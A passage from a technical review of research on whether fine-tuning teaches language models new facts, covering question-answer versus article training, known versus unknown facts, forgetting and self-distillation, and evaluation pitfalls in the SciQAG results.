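- the subject: a real entity, an invented one, or a character for the model to play
- the form of the training data: question-answer pairs, pairs within longer conversations, pairs in which the model plays a role, Wikipedia-style articles, or reasoning problems
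- the test: direct questions, conversational questions, role-play questions, filling a blank in an article, completing an article, or reasoning problems

The choice of facts makes this strong evidence about knowledge gain. For each real entity from a short Wikipedia article, Zhao and colleagues invented a counterpart. Gottfried Dienst, the Swiss referee of the 1966 World Cup final, became Gotthard Dietrich, another Swiss referee with a similar career. The researchers then wrote pairs of contradictory new facts about both the real and the invented entities. For example, Dietrich refereed in 14 countries in one version and 15 in the other. They chose at random which version to teach the model. The model could not have learned the result of that choice in pretraining, so a correct answer had to come from fine-tuning or a lucky guess. They also kept only test questions that a model could answer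 when the fact was in its prompt, which excluded unclear questions.

Each form of training data had about 200,000 characters for 20 facts. The table summarises how three of the five forms performed with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Flash showed the same pattern.

| Training data | Examples for 20 facts | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answer pairs | about 777 | Best or nearly best on every test except reasoning |
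| Wikipedia-style articles | about 100 | Low on every test, especially direct questions |
| Reasoning problems | about 340 | Best on reasoning, but weaker than pairs on direct questions |

Models trained on question-answer pairs and tested with questions had the highest accuracy in the comparison. This is partly to be expected, because models generally did better when the test resembled the training. But models trained on pairs were also better at filling in the missing facts of a Wikipedia-style article than models trained on such articles, which resemblance can't explain.

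#### Why pairs worked better than articles

Zhao and colleagues kept the density of information roughly equal, so the articles did not simply contain fewer facts. They suspect that models have trouble with random access, meaning recalling a fact from the middle of a long text when asked for it directly. The biography experiments also suggest this. One of Zhao and colleagues' training articles, about a shrub, gives the number of valleys where it grows, the length of its stems and the number of seeds it produces in a year. A model can learn to predict each number from the sentences before it without linking the number to the shrub's name.

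The form of the answers may also have helped. In the sample pairs, the answer usually repeats the question's subject, as in "Nadeem Faraz has cited 10 different authors as influences." Such an answer states the whole fact and could appear unchanged in an article. If full sentences are part of why pairs did so well on the article tests, pairs with very short answers, such as "The cubic form," may do less well on them.

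*Data Doping or True Intelligence?* (2025) taught models facts about events in 2024 that were too recent to be in their pretraining data. Models retained 48% of the facts after training on tasks such as answering questions or filling in blanks, but only 17% after training to translate the same content and 20% after training to convert it into a structured data format. In translation and conversion, the prompt already contains the fact, so the model can lower its loss by copying it. The model can't do this with a closed-book question, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. This suggests that researchers who want a model to memorise a paper's facts should leave the paper out of the prompt when they train the model on question-answer pairs.

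#### Numbers

Numerical facts were consistently harder to teach than categorical ones, and the gap was particularly wide for models that trained on articles. The wrong answers were nearly always of the right order of magnitude but not close to the right number. For example, one model said that an invented legal campaign had 912 donors when the answer was 578. The model may not have learned even the order of magnitude from training, because it could guess that such a campaign would have hundreds of donors. Zhao and colleagues have no convincing explanation for the gap, but one possibility is that a specific number has little connection with anything else the model knows about the subject.

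This matters for scientific papers because their results are often numbers. More than a quarter of the answers in SciQAG contain a number. On this evidence, a student model is more likely to learn that tantalum keeps LLZO cubic than that it raises the conductivity sixtyfold. Asked for the size of the increase, the model might give a plausible but wrong answer, such as "fortyfold".

#### The number of facts

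Accuracy fell as Zhao and colleagues raised the number of facts from 20 to 4,000, even though they increased the training data in proportion. The decline roughly followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of facts would cut accuracy by about the same factor. The exact shape of the decline is uncertain because they tested only three numbers of facts and trained only one model per setting at the two larger ones. They used LoRA throughout, and the limited capacity of the added matrices may account for part of the decline. If so, accuracy would fall less with full fine-tuning.

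The SciQAG training set contains 179,511 pairs, about 45 times the largest number of facts in these experiments, but it repeats each fact much less. Zhao and colleagues used 777 pairs for 20 facts, or about 39 pairs per fact, and went through the whole set 100 times, so the model was trained on each fact nearly 4,000 times. SciQAG's generator writes ten pairs per paper, and normally only one of them covers a given finding. To match that repetition, the training would have to repeat that one pair thousands of times in the same words.

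#### Reasoning

Models reasoned poorly with the new facts, even when they could state them in reply to a direct question. For example, a model might learn how many miles of trail an invented park ranger named Leif knows, and then be asked how far he would walk to cover half of them, which only requires halving the number. Training on reasoning problems improved the results, but they remained relatively low. *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* also found large drops in performance when models had to apply new facts in broader contexts.

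The tests may overstate the weakness a little. Some of the reasoning problems do not mention the fact, so the model has to realise that it is relevant. When Zhao and colleagues checked that the problems were solvable, they put the relevant facts in the prompt, which made their relevance easier to recognise. Newer models also reason at much greater length before they answer. This helps frontier models recall facts from pretraining, so it may help with facts from fine-tuning too. But a direct closed-book question is the easiest test of a taught fact, and a model that passes it may still fail a multi-hop question that combines the crystal form of doped LLZO with the conductivity of that form.

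Models learned facts about real and invented entities about as well as facts about a character they were to play. Zhao and colleagues conclude that teaching facts is not fundamentally different from teaching a style. They attribute the Wikipedia experiment's poor results to a combination of unfavourable conditions: it taught many facts, many of them numerical, through articles, and tested them in another format. Question-answer pairs from papers remove the format problem, but the facts are still numerous and often numerical.

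### Repetition and varied wording

A generator can at least restate each fact in more ways. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps, using 200 passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia. They had a language model rewrite each passage several times, trained a model on the rewrites, and asked it 974 questions about the passages without showing it the text. The trained model answered 58.2% correctly with five rewrites per passage, the number used in an earlier method, SEAL, and 70.74% with 27.

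Qwen2.5-7B both generated the question-answer pairs and was trained on them, which makes it less likely that knowledge from a separate teacher model affected the results. Some of the score probably reflects facts the model had learned before fine-tuning, because the passages come from Wikipedia. That can't easily explain the 12.5-point difference in score between the two amounts of training data, though the additional training may also have improved recall of those facts.

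It is less clear why the additional samples helped. Twenty-seven samples contain more repetition and more varied wording than five, and they probably also cover details that the first five left out. Tang and colleagues found that variety matters in its own right. Methods like SEAL, which use reinforcement learning to train the generator to write more useful text, can work well at small scale, but as the amount of text grows, their outputs become too similar and the gains shrink.

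SPA gets its variety from seven fixed prompts. One produces question-answer pairs that require critical thinking. The others produce key concepts, a mind map, implications, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and an explanation in the style of a teacher. Most of the training data is therefore not question-answer pairs, so the result supports varied treatment of a text more than the use of pairs. Tang and colleagues generated up to 3,200 samples per passage, or about 120 million tokens in total, 4,000 times the length of the original passages. At the same ratio, SciQAG's 22,743 papers would require about 450 billion tokens, assuming 5,000 tokens per paper.

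Generators also differ in how they distribute the extra text across facts. *Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a study of recent sporting events, compared training sets scaled by token count with sets scaled by fact count. Asking for ten pairs per paper is closer to the first approach, since one finding may appear in three pairs and another in none. A generator that first lists a paper's findings and then writes several pairs about each would spread the repetition more evenly, and could include reverse questions where they make sense.

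#### Changing the layout instead of the words

The teacher model may change a fact by mistake each time it paraphrases. For example, it might turn "tantalum replaced a tenth of the zirconium" into "the ceramic was one-tenth tantalum", which is a different composition. Zhu and colleagues avoid this risk by leaving the words alone and varying the formatting. They put the text in quotation marks, brackets or asterisks, or change its spacing and padding. They combine this with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favors weights at which small changes hardly affect the loss. They report clear improvements on invented biographies and on a set of Wikipedia articles from 2023.

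Adding a pair of brackets could help a model learn a fact because it changes the tokens around the fact. A model that has seen the same sentence in many layouts is less likely to depend on one exact sequence. Unlike rewording, formatting leaves the sentences in their original order, so it would not remove the misleading cues in Anya Forger's biography. For question-answer pairs, Zhu and colleagues therefore also vary the format of the questions, so that different versions of a question lead to the same answer.

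#### Reworded pairs from scientific papers

In *Augmenting Datasets for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models Using Semantic Variations*, Chen, Tang and Sleeman reworded question-answer pairs from real papers. They collected 116 papers on the slowing of a major Atlantic Ocean current and had GPT-4 write 25 pairs about each. Scientists then reviewed and edited the pairs, leaving 399. In the main experiment, GPT-4 wrote 19 new versions of each pair, expanding the set to 7,980. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model improved somewhat after training on part of the expanded set.

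A second experiment compared different degrees of rewording. Chen and colleagues took 100 training questions and created 30 versions of each, with low, medium or high similarity to the original. For comparison, they trained one model on exact duplicates and another on trivia from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Medium and high similarity worked best and trivia worked worst. They were surprised that the model trained only on duplicates did not do much worse than the one trained on high-similarity versions.

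This is weak evidence about storing facts. Chen and colleagues included the source text in the prompt during both training and testing, and the main comparison used 50 test questions that had not appeared in training in any wording. It therefore measured how well the model answered new questions about a text it was given, not whether rewording had helped it remember a fact it had been taught. The score measured how similar in meaning the model's answer was to the reference, and an answer with the wrong number or the wrong direction of change can still score high. The good result for duplicates would be expected if the model had mainly learned what kind of answer to give. A better test would ask about the facts in the training pairs, in new words and without the source, and compare students that had seen each pair 30 times in one wording with students that had seen it once in each of 30 wordings.

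More fine-tuning data can make a model worse at answering closed-book questions. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found that models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than models trained on 240. Results also depended on how well the models could already recall the facts in the training data.

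## Training on facts the model already knows and facts it does not

Question-answer pairs from real papers mix facts the model already knows with facts it does not, whereas invented facts are all new to it. For example, the student model almost certainly learned in pretraining what type 1 diabetes is, but almost certainly did not learn the conductivity of one particular doped ceramic. Several research groups have sorted training questions by whether the model could already answer them and compared the effects of training on each kind. Their results are the main evidence for the view that fine-tuning mostly brings out knowledge the model stored during pretraining.

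### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA*, the 2023 paper on teaching a model an assistant's style, named this view the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, only teaches it which format to use with users. If that is right, a small training set should be enough. LIMA's 1,000 examples reflect this idea, with prompts on many subjects and responses in one style.

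If the hypothesis also holds for pairs generated from papers, the higher scores they produce reflect access gain and format gain, with little knowledge gain. But LIMA's success is weak evidence for this, because a small amount of data being enough to teach a style doesn't rule out a large amount teaching facts. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) similarly objects that LIMA and its successors mainly tested chat, where a model needs mostly cosmetic changes.

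The hypothesis is also vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that it leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, so its supporters have offered different kinds of evidence. Some point to how few examples a model needs, some to how few parameters have to change, and others to the fact that a model can be steered without any training. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to measure the superficial part and found that it accounts for much of what alignment does, particularly in safety and detoxification, but not all of it. To find out whether this applies to facts, researchers need training sets that differ only in whether the model already knows the answers.

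### Training a model on its own wrong answers

In *Learning or Self-aligning?*, Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) built such training sets from multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law. Before fine-tuning a model, they asked it each question with a few worked examples in the prompt, a technique called few-shot prompting. The examples show the model the answer format without changing its weights, so a wrong answer is more likely to reflect missing knowledge. They then made three training sets of equal size for each model and subject.

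| Training set | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Those the model answered correctly | Correct |
| Unknown | Those the model answered wrongly | Correct |
| Own errors | The same as in the unknown set | The model's own wrong answers |

Each answer came with an explanation, and the researchers mixed in an equal amount of general instruction data. They trained Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023, on three passes through the data. They tested the models on held-out questions from the same source and on MMLU questions in the same subject and in other subjects.

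Models trained on known facts scored an average of 11.27 points higher than those trained on unknown facts on the held-out questions, and 14.58 points higher on MMLU questions in the same subject. Ren and colleagues report an average gap of 14.57 points for other subjects, but the individual scores they list give 10.24.

More surprisingly, models trained on their own errors also beat those trained on correct but unknown answers, by averages of 5.25, 9.78 and 6.97 points. They did so in 45 of 48 comparisons. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B after training on medicine, in percent:

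| Test | Known | Unknown | Own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out medical questions | 40.22 | 28.45 | 37.00 |
| MMLU, medicine | 39.82 | 37.26 | 41.46 |
| MMLU, other subjects | 39.97 | 36.75 | 40.94 |

Guessing would score 25% on the medical questions, so the model trained on correct but unknown answers did little better than chance.

Training on wrong answers can give better results than training on correct ones because the model already assigns the wrong answers the highest probability. It can lower its loss by learning the format, so little else needs to change. To learn a correct answer it didn't know, the model has to lower the probability of its top-ranked answer and raise that of another. Thousands of such changes can affect its answers to other questions.

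The way the sets were selected may also have contributed. In the unknown set, the model's first choice is always wrong, so a model can lower its loss by learning to avoid the option that looks best. That rule doesn't depend on the subject, and it would severely lower test scores. Mistral-7B scored 67.74% on MMLU's history questions after training on known history facts and 29.35% after training on unknown ones. Learning a bad rule for choosing options seems a more likely explanation for a fall almost to chance than forgetting thousands of separate facts.

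Ren and colleagues also mixed unknown facts with the model's own errors in different proportions, and a mixture most often did best. One would expect this if the avoidance rule caused the damage, because in a mixture the model's first choice is sometimes the answer it should give. Their own explanation is that a model does best when training leaves its ranking of the options largely unchanged. Across 96 trained models, closer agreement with the original ranking correlated with higher scores for Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, but the correlation for LLaMA-2-7B was weak and could be due to chance.

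In another experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote out the knowledge needed for each unknown question, and the researchers added it to the training prompt. The average score rose from 35.59% to 42.79%. With the fact in the prompt, the model could learn how to answer without storing anything. This protects the model's existing knowledge, but *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* found that it is a poor way to teach new facts.

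### Facts graded by how well the model knows them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, and short factual questions. The model had to write its answers, so it couldn't improve by avoiding the best-looking option. Before fine-tuning, they gave the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question. They used these answers to sort the questions into four grades.

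| Grade | Definition | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is always right | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer is sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only a sampled answer is ever right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | No attempt is right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

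The researchers made training sets of equal size with different shares of facts the model did not know, and trained the model on each set for 50 passes. The test questions were about people, places and things that were not in the training sets, so the model had to answer from what it had learned in pretraining.

It learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Accuracy on the validation questions, which the researchers used to monitor training, peaked after five to ten passes. By then the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples did no harm, and removing them from the training set hardly changed the test score. After 50 passes, the model answered every training question correctly, but it had become worse at the test questions. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results:

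$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model now answers correctly, and *u* is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training set. For example, learning where places are located made the model worse at naming the founders of companies, though the effect was less than half as large.

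Gekhman and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model could answer the question before fine-tuning. The worst case was a model trained only on unknown facts. It answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly when its validation performance peaked, but only 55.8% after 50 passes over the training data.

Training on maybe-known facts gave better overall results than training on highly known ones, and it raised accuracy on maybe-known test questions from 60.1% to 69.9%. This doesn't fit the idea that fine-tuning teaches only a format, because both training sets had the same format. Neither set contained the test facts, so the model improved by practising on facts it could recall only some of the time, which made it better at recalling other facts of that kind.

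These results also suggest a risk in the common practice of stopping training when the validation score peaks. When fine-tuning on papers, if the validation questions are about facts outside the training pairs, this practice selects a model that has learned few of the new findings. Any rise in its score comes mainly from better recall of facts it already knew.

### Why new facts disturb old ones

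Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in three newer models (Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5). They trained each on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. The smallest model learned 94.6% of the unknown facts, while its accuracy on highly known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points from a peak of 93%. Accuracy did not fall this way when the training set contained only known facts.

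They then found a way to avoid most of the damage. After one pass through the known facts, they saved a copy of the model, then trained the model on all the facts with a penalty for letting its output probabilities drift from the copy's. With this method, called self-distillation, accuracy on the other known facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Forgetting is therefore a side effect of the usual training method and not an unavoidable result of learning facts.

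To find out why learning new facts can make a model less accurate on facts it already knows, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the facts in both cases. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million realistic names, but never by more than 4 points with random identifiers. The cause is therefore unlikely to be a shortage of storage space or a habit of answering without knowing, since either should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount with both kinds of name.

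They explain the difference with a simple model of memory in which each subject has a key, a vector representing it inside the network, and each answer has a vector of its own. One training step on a new fact changes the score of answer *y* for an old subject by

$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle \times \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate, *u*ₐ is the vector of the newly taught answer and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The first product measures how strongly the step favours answer *y*, and the second measures how similar the two subjects are. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also makes "Greece" more probable for Milan, because the two names have similar keys. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding, that newly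 taught answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

If the same is true of materials, training a model on new facts from papers is risky. The name "tantalum-doped LLZO" closely resembles the names of other doped versions that the model may have read about. Learning one paper's result could disturb what the model knows about those other versions, which a battery researcher is likely to ask about next.

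Kaplan and colleagues also suggest that the interference may make an old fact harder to recall without erasing it. Some of the measured forgetting would then be a loss of access rather than of knowledge.

### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Some of the damage can be undone after training. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* trained LLaMA-3-8B on 1,920 facts that the model had failed to state in any of 210 attempts, then reset the weights that had changed most relative to their starting values. Resetting 20% of the weights raised accuracy on other questions from 44.96% to 54.81%, while recall of the taught facts fell only from 16.56% to 15.16%. Much of the change in the weights had evidently harmed old knowledge without helping the model store the new facts. Resetting 60% left the model almost unable to answer anything.

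The researchers conclude that up to 90% of the parameter updates don't improve the model's knowledge. This figure is a share of the total relative change in the weights, and relative change is largest for weights that started close to zero, so it doesn't mean that 90% of the weights could be reset.

They also compared the models' output probabilities before and after training. The more these had changed, the worse a model did on the facts it had originally known best. This fits the success of self-distillation, which limits that change.

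Kaplan and colleagues looked at which parts of the network learn facts. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The table shows the results of training only one of the two.

| Part trained | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on known facts in the training set | Accuracy on other known facts |
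|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Both | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |

The attention-only model learned to answer in the right format but learned almost no new facts. A model can therefore get better at formatting answers, or at retrieving facts it already knows, without learning new ones.

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared the original and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2, in four sizes, and of Mistral-7B to find which layers change. In the largest OLMo2 model, fine-tuning hardly changed the internal representations in the first 56 of about 64 layers. Their similarity to the original model's representations stayed above 0.98 in those layers, where 1 means no difference, and fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The weights also changed more in layers closer to the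 output.

This seems to support the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the last layers turn the model's internal state into words. But the study measured changes only in the attention weights, which learned almost no facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. It also didn't test whether the models learned any particular facts from their fine-tuning data. The layers that change most also aren't necessarily the best ones to train. When Zhao, Gong and colleagues trained a LoRA on only some of OLMo2-7B's layers, the upper-middle ones gave the best result on school mathematics, 37.5% compared with 28% for a LoRA on all layers.

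### Removing unknown claims from longer answers

An answer generated from a paper can contain several claims, only some of which are new to the student. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing the new claims from human-written answers to 3,468 general-purpose prompts. GPT-5-mini divided each answer into claims and wrote five questions about every claim that required knowledge. The student, Qwen 3 4B, answered each question twice before training. A claim counted as known if answers to at least two questions supported it and answers to at most two contradicted it. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the training answers without the unknown claims, which made up about a fifth of the claims that required knowledge.

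Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the claims in the student's biographies after it was trained on the original answers, and 56.2% after it was trained on the rewritten answers. With the rewritten answers, the student made fewer errors partly because it wrote much less. It declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561.

In a more controlled experiment, Becker and colleagues kept the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data the same and varied only the share of known claims in the answers.

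| Known claims in the training answers | Supported claims in biographies | Biographies declined, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

Training data that was half unknown did about as much harm as data that was all unknown, whereas in Gekhman and colleagues' formula the harm grows in proportion to the unknown share. If some training answers go beyond what the model knows, it may learn to answer even when it doesn't know. When every answer stays within its knowledge, the 302 refusals in the training data can teach it when to decline. The average number of claims per training answer also varied, from 16.5 to 12.6, so the comparison is imperfect.

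Gekhman and colleagues had found a similar result with short answers. When they replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", longer training no longer reduced the model's accuracy on the questions it answered. After 50 passes, it answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right.

Both methods make sense for a general assistant, but they would defeat the purpose of training on papers. Applied to the LLZO passage, Becker and colleagues' method would probably delete the sixtyfold rise in conductivity and keep whatever the student already knew about ceramics.

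### Hard to teach or impossible to teach?

These experiments show that teaching a model unknown facts is slow and can damage its other knowledge, but not that it is impossible. Their main scores come from questions about facts outside the training set, so a model could learn everything in that set and still score lower than before.

In some of these studies, the models also saw each fact only a few times. Ren and colleagues made three passes over the data, and the researchers who reset the weights of LLaMA-3-8B made one. In *From Style to Facts*, which found that question-answer pairs can teach facts, the model trained on each fact nearly 4,000 times. Gekhman and colleagues made 50 passes, which was enough for the model to learn every unknown fact, at least in the wording of the training question.

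A model learns something about the facts it is trained on even in a single pass. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* reports scores for LLaMA-3-8B on the 1,920 facts in each training set and on untaught facts of the same grade. Comparing the two gives a rough estimate of how much the model learned about the taught facts themselves.

| Untrained model's success rate | Taught facts | Untaught facts of the same grade | Difference in points |
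|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.8% | 14.8 |
| Above 0%, up to 25% | 62.8% | 40.1% | 22.7 |
| Above 25%, up to 50% | 83.4% | 75.6% | 7.8 |
| Above 50%, up to 75% | 89.5% | 85.9% | 3.6 |
| Above 75% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 0.2 |

The format was the same for taught and untaught facts, so format gain can't explain the differences. For facts in the top row, the model had never produced the right answer before training, so most of the 14.8 points are probably knowledge gain. The difference is largest for facts the model could already state occasionally, where one more exposure seems to have made a weak association usable. The test used the same wording as the training, which weakens the comparison.

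Models learn more facts with more passes over the training data. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* trained a model on the code numbers of 800 medical terms. The share of codes the model gave correctly rose from 2.8% before training to 71.9% after 20 passes. Terms with some trace in the pretrained model took an average of 2.9 passes to learn, compared with 11.4 for terms without one. Code numbers are arbitrary, so the model could hardly have worked them out from its other knowledge.

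Newer models can also learn to use new facts. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on questions that required them to apply a new fact, combine it with others or reason about a counterfactual. Models trained on one repeated statement of each fact were 26 to 28 points less accurate under strict marking than under lenient marking. For models trained on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Training on varied recall questions and paraphrases helped the models use the facts even without examples of such use.

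The best-supported argument against teaching facts by fine-tuning is that it damages the model's existing knowledge. This damage appears in PaLM 2-S, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and Becker and colleagues found a similar effect on long answers in Qwen 3. The evidence that wrong answers can be better training data than right ones is weaker because it comes from multiple-choice questions and models from 2023. One model learned 94.6% of 8,000 unknown facts, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the superficial alignment hypothesis, that fine-tuning adds no knowledge.

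A single test score can therefore miss what a model learned or what it lost in fine-tuning. Besides forgetting old knowledge, the model can get worse at other tasks, such as following instructions. Most questions on a broad science test have nothing to do with the training papers, so the test mainly measures whether the model has forgotten old knowledge or become better or worse at recalling it. A closed-book test written from the same papers measures whether the model learned the new facts, but misses what it has forgotten elsewhere. Depending on which test it reported, a laboratory could conclude that the same model had learned nothing or that it had improved without getting worse at anything.

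## Score changes caused by answer format and test habits

Fine-tuning on the SciQAG pairs barely raised LLaMA's score on SciQ, and the fall in parse failures was enough to explain the gain. The figures that Wan and colleagues reported also show roughly how many answers changed. The model was LLaMA-1, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. Both versions had trained on 10,000 SciQ examples before the test on 1,000 others, and the published rates work out to these counts:

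| | Original LLaMA-1 | LLaMA-1 trained on the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 895 | 904 |
| Wrong option | 64 | 79 |
| Parse failure | 41 | 17 |
| Accuracy on parseable answers | 93.3% | 92.0% |

If parse failures were scored as wrong answers, which Wan and colleagues don't specify, the version trained on the pairs had 24 fewer parse failures, nine more correct answers and 15 more answers that were readable but wrong. If nothing changed on the other questions, it got nine of the 24 newly readable answers right, or 38%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

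If Wan and colleagues instead excluded parse failures, then 89.5% and 90.4% are the accuracies on parseable answers, and the scores over all 1,000 questions would be 85.8% and 88.9%. Most of that gain would still come from fewer parse failures (about 2.1 points) rather than better answers (about 0.9).

Chance can also move these scores. For two accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, each measured on *n* questions, the standard error of the difference is

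$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For scores of 89.5% and 90.4% on 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so the 0.9-point gain could easily be chance. The 1.4-point drop on parseable answers, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, could easily be chance too. Only the 2.4-point fall in the parse-failure rate, with a standard error of about 0.75 points, is too large to attribute to chance. The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, but both models answered the same questions, so the true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller.

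SciQ is also a poor test of what a model learned from the pairs, because its questions range from elementary to college level, while the pairs are about research findings.

### Open-ended answers and automated graders

Wan and colleagues also tested the models on open-ended questions generated from papers, and a language model graded each answer from 1 to 5. The gains look much larger on these questions.

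| Model | Completeness | Accuracy | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA-1 | 2.78 | 2.96 | 3.29 |
| LLaMA-1 trained on the pairs | 3.15 | 3.89 | 4.39 |
| LLaMA-2-chat | 4.71 | 4.47 | 4.76 |
| GPT-4 | 4.90 | 4.94 | 4.99 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that LLaMA-1 learned how to answer science questions and also "internalized some scientific knowledge". The first claim is easier to accept than the second. The test questions came from papers kept out of the training set, so the training pairs would contain the answers only where a training paper and a test paper overlap. Some do, because papers in one field repeat a lot of background. But most of the rise in scores more likely came from the model getting better at using knowledge it already had and at answering in the expected format.

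LLaMA-1 could improve a lot just by learning the answer format. Meta had trained it only to predict text, and such a model may respond to a question by drifting off the subject or writing more questions. LLaMA-2-chat, a version of Meta's next model trained as an assistant, beat the fine-tuned LLaMA-1 on all three ratings without training on any SciQAG pairs. But LLaMA-2 also had better pretraining, and Wan and colleagues let LLaMA-2-chat write up to 1,024 tokens, compared with 512 for the fine-tuned LLaMA-1, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of assistant training. They did not train LLaMA-1 on an equal number of pairs about something other than science, which would have been a better comparison.

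The grader received only the question and the answer, without the paper or a reference answer, so it had to judge accuracy from its own knowledge. This works for textbook chemistry but not for a measurement that appears in a single paper. If a model's answer gave a fortyfold increase in LLZO's conductivity from tantalum doping when the paper reported sixtyfold, the grader could not detect the error.

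Its instructions also favoured detailed answers by reserving the top completeness rating for those with "sufficient background and supporting details and evidence". SciQAG's generator had instructions to write concise answers, so a model that imitates them would lose marks for completeness. Consistent with this, completeness rose by only 0.37 after training, compared with 0.93 for accuracy and 1.10 for reasonableness.

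Language models that judge answers have such preferences even when nobody asks for them. Earlier studies, reviewed in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), found that LLM judges favour longer answers more than people do and are swayed by fake references and rich formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured the effect of formatting with pairs of answers that had identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five language models tested chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to neutral.

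Those judges compared two answers side by side, whereas Wan and colleagues' grader rated one at a time, so the size of the bias may not carry over. But fine-tuning routinely changes the length and layout of a model's answers, and a grader with these preferences would change its scores as a result. Researchers can check for this by having the grader rate the same answer in several styles before using it to compare models. *Judging the Judges* found that bias towards whichever answer comes first, which older studies warned about most, had become negligible in all five models. Swapping the order of the answers therefore no longer addresses the main problem.

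### Predicting material properties

SciQAG's best evidence for something beyond format comes from a different kind of task. Wan and colleagues took the original LLaMA-1 and the version trained on the pairs, fine-tuned both to predict properties of materials and molecules, and compared the results. These are six of the tasks:

| Task | Measure | Original | Trained on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which region of light a molecule absorbs | F1, higher is better | 0.596 | 0.729 |
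| Whether a porous crystal is stable in water | F1, higher is better | 0.809 | 0.931 |
| Whether an alloy forms a metallic glass | F1, higher is better | 0.813 | 0.872 |
| Band gap of a compound | Average error, lower is better | 0.435 | 0.384 |
| Yield strength of a steel | Average error, lower is better | 464 | 185 |
| Lipophilicity of a molecule | Average error, lower is better | 1.195 | 1.180 |

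F1 is a classification score that balances false alarms against missed cases. All nine classification and regression tasks improved, though some by very little. If the pairs made no difference, the chance of all nine improving would be 1 in 512. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because all nine comparisons start from the same two models, and one lucky training run could help with every task.

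The steel result is the most dramatic but among the least reliable, because the whole dataset has only 312 steels and a few very wrong predictions can dominate the average error. The light-absorption result is more convincing because the test had 1,032 molecules, and a 13-point gain on that many molecules is far larger than chance would produce.

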